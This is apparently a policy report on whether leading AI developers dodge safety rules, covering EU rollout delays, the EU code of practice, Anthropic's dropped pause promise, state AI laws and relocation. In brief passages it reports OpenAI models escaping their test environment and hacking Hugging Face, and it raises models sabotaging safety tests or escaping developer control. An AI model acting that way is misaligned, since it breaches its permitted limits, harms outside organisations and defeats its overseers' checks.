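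A company can also stay in the market and comply badly. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, checked the required summaries of training data when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* also describes gaps in the published summaries. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but did not say which version, so outsiders can't tell which pages the models were trained on.

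These summaries concern transparency and copyright more than safety, but there may be similar problems with safety duties. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it, and the Commission would not say when it received the report. A developer that files late or incomplete documents avoids some of the burden without giving up any European customers, and until the Commission fines someone, this may be cheaper than leaving.

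### What has arrived late since August?

The clearest delays since enforcement began involve AI agents that work continuously on a user's behalf, for example by managing email and calendars. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026, but left out Europe at first (Schock 2026, *OpenAI Dots*). It extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland 64 days later, on 2 December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

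Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September, at first only in the United States, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse reached Canada next, then the UK in November. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) dates the EU launch to 7 December, 90 days after the American one. Anthropic's Claude Duet, which started as a research preview on 21 October, had not reached European consumers by early December, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026).

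It is not clear why the companies waited. The UK and Switzerland are not subject to the EU's AI Act, yet they waited as long for Dots as the EU did. That suggests the delay came from something the three places share, such as similar privacy laws, or from a business decision to treat Europe as one region. Privacy law is a plausible reason because an agent that reads people's email raises obvious privacy questions.

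Muse is better evidence of an effect specific to the EU, because the UK got it before the EU did. But Meta was releasing it in stages anyway, starting with one country. The Digital Markets Act is a somewhat less likely cause because Muse does not currently count as a "core platform service" under it, as iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) explains.

There is another reason to doubt that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models caused these delays. Those rules apply to the model, whatever app it runs in. A company that sells a model to European developers while holding back an agent built on it is still subject to them. Since August 2026, no leading developer is known to have withheld from Europe a general-purpose model that it released publicly elsewhere. (The public record is incomplete, and the Commission has declined to say which model versions are available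 in the EU.)

Meta's behaviour is especially informative because it used to withhold more than the others and in 2025 refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models. It brought Muse to the EU four months after enforcement began. Constantin reported in October that the agent's paid tier would run on Muse Wonder, which Meta says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. If Meta sells that tier in Europe, it will be offering one of its most capable models under the rules that are said to drive such models away.

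### Licences that exclude Europeans

A developer of open-weight models can also use the licence to exclude Europeans, as Meta did with multimodal Llama. When Meta announced the policy in July 2024, it said it would still release text-only models in Europe, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU*.

That reassurance meant little once Meta released the first Llama 4 models, on 5 April 2025 according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Meta had built them to handle images as well as text from the start, so there was no text-only version for Europeans to fall back on. The restriction, which had covered only part of the Llama family, now covered all of its newest generation, even though Meta had not made it stricter.

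Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, but it is unclear which law it had in mind. Its dispute with the Irish regulator was going on at the time, which suggests privacy law, but some press coverage also linked the decision to the AI Act's deadlines. The exclusion is also an odd response to privacy law. If Meta's use of personal data in training was unlawful, refusing to license the finished model to a company in Paris would not make it lawful. A lawyer might still recommend the exclusion so that Meta could argue it never supplied the model in Europe.

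Tencent, a Chinese technology company, excludes more places. Its licence for HunyuanVideo, an open-weight video generator from December 2024, does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Tencent gives no reason in the licence, and safety law doesn't explain the choice of places very well. The UK had no general AI law, and South Korea's parliament passed one only later that month. All three places have demanding privacy laws, which could be the reason. Copyright is another possibility, since MiniMax partly blames copyright lawsuits for the exclusions in its own video licence.

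These licences put European companies at a disadvantage, because a business with lawyers is unlikely to build on a model it has no right to use. They probably do much less to stop individuals, who can download copies from elsewhere.

### Europe's wait for Mythos 5

Europe has also had to wait for models that their developers consider too dangerous for general release. GovAI lists Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind among the models that companies released only to selected organisations in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later version of Claude Mythos, has powerful hacking abilities. ENISA got access to it in September 2026, three months after the selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

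This delay matters for security because an agency that protects European networks would like to know what a model can do before attackers have something similar. But it does not show that a developer was escaping European rules, since Anthropic had restricted the model everywhere and the American export controls of June also hindered access. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than their own regulation.

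The AI Act may even have helped ENISA get access. The Commission gained the power to demand access for testing about five weeks before ENISA's access became public. But the Commission was also in close contact with Anthropic, so the company may have agreed without pressure.

Mythos 5 complicates any count of models missing from places with stricter rules. A developer that takes more precautions will release its most dangerous models to fewer people, and Europeans will often have to wait. In a simple count, this looks the same as avoiding strict rules, even though the developer has added safety terms of its own.

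### Are companies making a political point?

CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to undermine the rules. The companies say they are just being careful. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called Apple's decision to hold back its AI features a "stunning open declaration" of anticompetitive behaviour.

Meta has used the delays to argue for weaker rules. In September 2024, two months after announcing that it would withhold multimodal Llama, it drafted an open letter that more than 50 companies signed, including Ericsson and Spotify. The companies warned that unless policymakers modernised the GDPR, other countries would build on technology that Europeans could not get. A company making this argument benefits when there is a well-known product that Europeans can't have.

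The legal obstacles were real, however. The Irish regulator objected to Meta's training plan and to Bard, and a company that ignored it risked a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The companies also eventually brought most of the products to Europe. CEPA expects this to continue, because most companies will find the European market too lucrative to ignore. Anthropic's handling of Claude 3 Opus would have been a weak protest, since European businesses could use the model from the first day.

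Both explanations can be true, since a company might delay a product because its lawyers are worried and then publicise the delay because its lobbyists find it useful. It is harder to tell whether companies waited longer than the law required. Multimodal Llama is the most suspicious case, because Meta kept the exclusion for years, gave only a vague reason, and still let companies outside Europe sell products built on the models to Europeans.

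The timing of the delays counts against the idea that companies used them mainly to put pressure on politicians. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that in 2026 the European Parliament was considering changes meant to make data rules more workable for AI. That would have been a good opportunity to apply pressure, but the delays in GovAI's data stopped. However, the proposed changes were themselves a concession to the companies' complaints, so the companies may have felt that the earlier delays had already worked.

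## Do leading developers refuse or loosen voluntary safety commitments?

A developer can escape a voluntary commitment without leaving any market by refusing to sign it or by rewriting it. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI models in 2025, but it trailed the main signatories at the time and its stated objections were not specifically about safety. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development is better evidence that strict commitments don't last, because Anthropic was a leading developer and the promise was clearly about safety.

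### What the EU's code offers

The AI Act sets duties for makers of general-purpose models but leaves open how they should meet them. Thirteen independent experts drew up a voluntary code to fill the gap, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. It has three chapters:

- Transparency, which includes a standard form for documenting a model.
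- Copyright, which covers the copyright policy that the Act requires every developer to have.
- Safety and Security, which describes how to manage the risks of the most advanced models. It matters only to the few developers whose models the Act classes as a systemic risk.

Only the code's third chapter contains safety terms in the sense used here, so a company could reject the code for reasons unrelated to safety.

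A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. Signatories also sit on a task force, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that works on how to apply the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that people expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

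That accusation is exaggerated, but the code is not an ordinary voluntary promise. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance by other means. It therefore gains very little by refusing, whereas signing brings a real benefit.

### Who signed, and why Meta didn't

The Commission's list had 21 full signatories by September 2026, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

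xAI did the opposite of what one would expect if safety terms were driving developers away. It accepted the safety chapter and rejected the rest, complaining that the copyright provisions were an overreach. It now has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta's reasons were less specific. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also warned that the code would hold back frontier AI in Europe, but did not name any safety measure that Meta objected to.

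Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is surprising, because the code's main attraction is legal certainty. The complaint makes more sense if Meta feared that signing would commit it to things the Act does not require. If copyright had been the only problem, though, Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. There is no deadline for signing, and more than a year later Meta had still not done so. Either it also objects to something in the safety chapter, or it doesn't want to endorse any part of a law it is lobbying to change, and its public statements are consistent with both explanations.

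Meta is still bound by the Act's safety duties despite refusing. It lost a convenient way to show that it meets them, and it has continued to release AI products in Europe.

### Were the companies that stayed out more capable?

In the summer of 2025, the signatories mostly had stronger models than the companies that stayed out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made many of the best models, and xAI had just released Grok 4, which led several benchmarks. Among the companies that stayed out, Meta had disappointed many developers with its newest models, the Llama 4 family. DeepSeek, which also stayed out, was the main exception because it had R1.

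The difference is less clear now. The strongest public models still come from signatories, but by their makers' accounts Meta's Muse Wonder and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rival them in some areas. Z.ai is not on the Commission's list either. (A company that is missing from the list has not necessarily refused. Some Chinese developers may simply see little benefit in signing.)

The leading signatories have also stayed while their models became far more capable and the European Commission gained the power to fine them. The companies missing from later copies of the list are small. Accexible, for example, was once on the Commission's list but had gone by September 2026. The Commission gives no reason, so Accexible may have withdrawn or just stopped making models.

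### Clauses about rivals

The code's signatories agree to the same text, but each company writes its own frontier safety framework and can make its safeguards depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model reaches the High level in biology, for example, if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing the model. A model at the Critical level could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

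A section on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI relax these requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

The third condition stops OpenAI from adopting weaker safeguards than a careless rival, but it still lets the least careful company determine how far OpenAI's safeguards can fall. The first condition is weaker than it looks because once one dangerous model is available, a second adds less risk, so each company can reasonably conclude that its own release makes little difference. If five companies reason this way, the combined effect could be large. OpenAI also makes the judgement itself, although it must announce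 the change, which gives outsiders a chance to challenge it.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, or even a critical-risk one if a rival had released something similar. The clause about rivals is the more important loosening. The change to the risk limit is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do without them. A highly capable model with excellent safeguards could have passed under either version.

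OpenAI (2026) said in May that its framework remained the foundation of its approach. It also published a separate document to show how its practices meet the EU's code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI can relax its own framework, but it would still have those legal duties.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a similar reservation with fewer conditions. Google DeepMind may make its adoption of the framework's measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The reasoning is that some safeguards protect the public only if all developers use them. For example, securing a model's weights against theft achieves much less if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from another company.

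From October 2024, Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the American government to regulate. Anthropic loosened the policy much further in 2026.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with a set of capabilities and the safeguards needed to contain them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if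 its safety work fell behind.

The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone. In place of the old promise, the policy has three main parts:

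- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, safeguards and other safety work. Anthropic will grade its own progress, but describes these as goals and not "hard commitments".
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts will review some of them.
- A set of conditional commitments applies only where Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following the industry-wide recommendations too.

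Anthropic's policy makes its weakest commitments for the most capable models. For a model that could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, and expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry. It makes no such promise for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It expects to lead the industry in safety at that stage, but will not guarantee how safe such advanced AI would be.

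Anthropic's explanation is that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

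However, Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for a race in which keeping the promise would be harmful, but no rival had yet put it in that position.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard its change to the policy as a broken commitment, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI company worthless. Many expect Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Mowshowitz also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz calls oversimplified but not wrong.

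In Anthropic's defence, it had always said that it would revise the policy, and it changed the promise openly before the promise required a pause. The new policy also adds duties, such as the regular Risk Reports. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, an April update clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Another update that month let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

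But every company can already pause if it chooses. The old promise was valuable because employees, rivals and governments could learn from it what Anthropic would do when stopping became expensive. They can rely very little on such a promise if the company can withdraw it shortly before keeping it becomes expensive. By the definition used here, this is defection, since Anthropic abandoned a safety term it had set for itself.

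Nobody had directly tightened the policy beforehand, but a promise of this kind gets stricter as models improve, because each new level of capability requires stronger safeguards. The most capable developer usually reaches the demanding levels first, so it has the earliest reason to abandon the promise.

### Too strict, or unfair to whoever keeps it?

A company might drop a commitment because it is too hard to keep, or because its rivals don't have to keep it. A milder promise might have survived if Anthropic's was too strict. But if the problem was that competitors were free to carry on, a milder promise would only have delayed the same decision, and it would work better to bind all the leading developers. Anthropic recommends something like this, with third parties judging each developer's case for safety.

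Anthropic's stated reason is close to a result in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader may pause or race depending entirely on what it expects its rival to do. The conditional commitments also fit this explanation, since a company that disliked the safeguards themselves would have no reason to promise them under any conditions. But the commitments require nothing of Anthropic until its rivals act, and Anthropic decides whether the rivals have done enough. By September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the most outspoken supporters of an industry-wide slowdown. His support is also consistent with worrying about rivals, though calling for a slowdown is much easier than slowing down.

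The timing partly supports the other explanation. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the old policy's next threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. So the old policy was about to become harder to satisfy, whatever competitors were doing.

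Anthropic had also loosened an awkward requirement before, without mentioning rivals. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights, and called the change a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

The two explanations overlap, because much of the harm a pause does to a developer comes from competition. A six-month pause might ruin a developer that stopped alone but be tolerable if its rivals stopped too. Anthropic probably would have needed to revise its detailed thresholds even without competitors, since it wrote them before it knew how to measure the relevant capabilities. It is harder to see why it would have abandoned its promise to pause if its rivals had made the same promise.

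Companies sometimes stop on their own. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model. Halting one release is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development for as long as safety requires, but competition evidently doesn't rule out every unilateral delay.

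### Do weaker terms attract more companies?

Two agreements in the autumn of 2026 required little of the companies that signed them. One was a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

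The Paris Call followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to build ways to shut models down, and to support independent testing where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, but did not agree on a response. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration set no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA complained it lacked teeth.

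The table shows which of five major American developers accepted each agreement.

| Developer | Safety chapter of the EU code | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |

The Paris Call attracted two of the five companies, while the EU's code attracted four, even though the code is considerably more detailed and helps the Commission to enforce a law. This suggests that weak terms are not enough to attract companies. Strictness is an especially poor explanation for Google's absence, since Google had already accepted the stricter code. Neither Google nor Meta is known to have explained its absence, and the Paris Call was still open to new signatures.

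Companies seem to care about what they get in return and who is asking. The EU's code makes it easier to comply with the law. The White House accord offered the president's goodwill. He had promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, and his government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that June. The Paris Call offered little beyond good publicity. Although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, the American government did not sign it. This may have discouraged some American companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft still signed.

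Weak terms may have helped more with governments than with companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Seven of those nine companies had already signed the EU's code in full. The other two, Hugging Face and the AI video company Synthesia, are not leading developers.

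## Can a leading AI developer move to a more lenient jurisdiction?

No leading developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters or research to escape AI safety terms. The best-known threats involve OpenAI, which withdrew one within two days and reportedly considered another move because of a corporate restructuring. A move from California to another American state would be legal but would achieve little, because state AI laws depend more on where a company does business than on where it is based. A move abroad might achieve more, but the American government could probably stop it.

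### What OpenAI said about leaving

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that he objected to the draft's "high risk" category, which might have subjected ChatGPT and GPT-4 to extra safety requirements. Two days later he tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

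Altman's threat is the closest of these to a leading developer threatening to leave because of safety terms. But he made it conditional on OpenAI being unable to comply, and he dropped it a year before the Act became law. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own duties, so nobody found out what OpenAI would have done under the draft. In a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) described itself as the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the EU's code of practice.

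The next warning concerned SB 1047, a California bill from 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, have outsiders audit them every year, and be able to shut them down promptly. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. OpenAI never said that it would leave the state. It mainly asked for federal rules instead of state ones.

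Wiener replied that leaving would not help, since the bill covered any company doing business in California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no company had to decide whether to leave.

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California. The reason was not a safety law but OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit business, and a $19 billion funding deal depended on that plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* explains that a coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions wanted the state's attorney general to check the plan against charity law. An OpenAI spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move.

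OpenAI stayed in California under an agreement it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) in October 2025. It promised to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its boards' legal duties, and to give 21 days' notice before moving them. Those terms would not prevent a determined company from leaving. But the agreement also made a previously internal safety power part of a deal with the state, by confirming that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

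The agreement also shows that relocating might have achieved little. California's attorney general supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit, which is governed by Delaware law, was already one of them.

### What companies did when state laws passed

After the veto, California passed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315.

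| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must be able to shut models down | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The leading developers responded to SB 53 by publishing compliance frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and kept it separate from its voluntary policy, according to TensorFeed. So when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it still had to comply with SB 53. OpenAI published its equivalent framework in May.

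There is no sign that the New York and Illinois laws have led any developer to relocate, but this is weak evidence so far because neither law has taken effect. Illinois will be the better test because the audit its law requires is a substantial new duty. However, Particle News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups criticised it.

The penalties give companies little reason to leave. The maximum fine in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a developer that objects to the audit, skipping it and paying the fine would be far cheaper than giving up its customers in Illinois.

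These laws are also a poor test of what strict terms would do, because companies helped soften them. Winshell reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. CSIS found that lawmakers added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and then removed it, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. New York's governor later had RAISE rewritten to follow California's law more closely, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta opposed SB 1047 and, through trade groups, RAISE.

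Warnings about an exodus may therefore have affected the laws even though no exodus happened. It is hard to say how much, since companies also argued that the bills were badly drafted and that safety was a federal matter.

### Why moving to another state achieves little

A developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas but still sold its models to Californians would escape very little regulation. New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", and California's has no such geographical limit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. To avoid New York's law, a company would have to stop offering its models to New Yorkers as well as move its staff. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty,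 2026).

A state's rules can also spread to places where they have no legal force. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* describes two forms of it. In one, other states copy the rule, as when twelve eastern states asked in 1994 to adopt California's car emissions standards. In the other, companies follow the rule everywhere because making two versions of a product would cost more, which is why people far from California see its cancer warnings on packaging.

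Companies are more likely to follow a state's rule everywhere under five conditions, which Josephson takes from Anu Bradford's work on the EU:

- The state's market is too large to give up.
- The state has the expertise and resources to enforce the rule.
- Its lawmakers want strict standards.
- Companies can't avoid the rule by moving whatever it regulates.
- Making a separate version for the state would be expensive.

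Josephson applied these conditions to AI before California had any of the laws above. Josephson estimated about an 80% chance that companies would follow Californian rules everywhere if the rules covered training data or were risk-based like the EU's, but only about 20% if they applied above a certain amount of training computation. The public didn't seem to want compute-based rules, and a developer could avoid them by selling Californians a copy of the model saved before training crossed the threshold.

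SB 53 uses a computation threshold, yet it has spread more widely than Josephson's forecast suggests. New York and Illinois both built on it, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". One reason may be that Josephson was considering rules that require safety features in the model itself, whereas SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A developer can't publish a safety framework for Californians only, and it would gain little by running a careful safety process for only some customers.

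The legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks separate versions are impractical for a different reason. In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he argues that training takes months and developers can't train a different model for each state. A state that regulates training therefore regulates it for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. Frazier considers this unconstitutional, but admits that the courts have never clearly said where the limit lies.

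a16z, a venture capital firm with an interest in the outcome, makes a similar case based on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade between them. It concedes that the Supreme Court recently narrowed the doctrine. The Trump administration also created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer that wanted to escape SB 53 would do better to support such a challenge than to move to Texas, because a court could free it from the law without costing it any Californian customers or staff.

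### From opposing the laws to asking for more

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, links the request to an incident in July, when two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

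The request is narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the July hack well but might not cover a model sabotaging its own developer's safety tests.

Anthropic went further in a letter to Newsom dated 15 October. According to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company proposed that independent evaluators report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Outside auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would pay into a state-run fund rather than pay the auditors directly. OpenAI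 sent its own proposals five days later, supporting auditors inside companies and shutdown controls, but not court orders to block models.

The day after the date on Anthropic's letter, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too would let a court block a model, but only if the government proved a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and its successors.

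Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI bill made safety advocates furious, and *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out their objections. They compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and said Anthropic's version would make it harder to block a dangerous model. The draft also set no standards for evaluators, whom developers could pay directly. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

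Anthropic may have sincerely wanted a single national system, and the thresholds for harm in its draft are much the same as those in California's laws. Still, a federal law that replaces stricter state laws would give a developer most of what it could hope to gain by moving to a lenient state, without having to move. In 2025, Meta campaigned for federal law to override state AI laws, and OpenAI's letter about SB 1047 also asked for federal rules in place of state ones, but these efforts, like Anthropic's draft, were lobbying rather than defection.

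The requests for stricter law are still hard to reconcile with the idea that safety terms drive leading developers away. Asking for a law takes little effort, and a large company may expect the law to burden its rivals more. But a company preparing to leave California would have little reason to ask the state for auditors in its offices.

### Could an American developer move abroad?

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could stop a leading developer from emigrating, and probably would. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, has in mind a company that wants to be free of the American government altogether. Renting computers from Amazon or Microsoft would leave the company exposed to American orders, so it would have to take everything it needs with it:

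- Chips. Advanced AI chips fall under export controls that the president can change without Congress. Taking them out of the country counts as an export even if the company sells them to nobody.
- Money. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners, after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood expects the loss of powerful AI to qualify.
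- Model weights. The government could use the same emergency powers to block the transfer of weights and other intellectual property. If the company took them secretly, a very capable model would appear abroad with no sign of anyone having trained it.
- Staff. The government probably couldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own savings. But Redwood doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with the companies that stayed.

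Moving in secret would not work either. A leading developer would need millions of chips, whereas smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time, and hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan.

The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again. Redwood thinks it would then lose its place at the frontier unless it was already extremely far ahead. The government could threaten to cut off any chip manufacturer that supplied the company, and every major international bank would have to choose between serving it and keeping access to the American market. The company would also struggle to pay its employees. Moving to a friendly country might not help, since the United States has pressured allies before, for example over chip sales to China and sanctions on Iran.

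If this is right, threats to leave the country should not worry American lawmakers much. The argument is strongest on chips and money, where the law is clearest. It is weaker on politics, because it assumes that a president would want to keep the company enough to act. Redwood points to broad bipartisan support for keeping AI development in the United States, and expects a departure to cause such a shock that the president would have to respond. That seems likely for OpenAI or Anthropic, but a president might not care as much about a developer that had fallen behind.

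### Testing the argument

The US government has used export controls against a leading developer. According to CSIS, a directive issued on 12 June 2026 blocked people who aren't American citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

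This supports Redwood's argument. An administration that generally opposed AI regulation used export controls against one of the country's best AI companies, and it applied them to the models themselves, not just to chips. If it could stop foreigners from using a model, it would presumably try to stop the company from moving that model's weights to another country.

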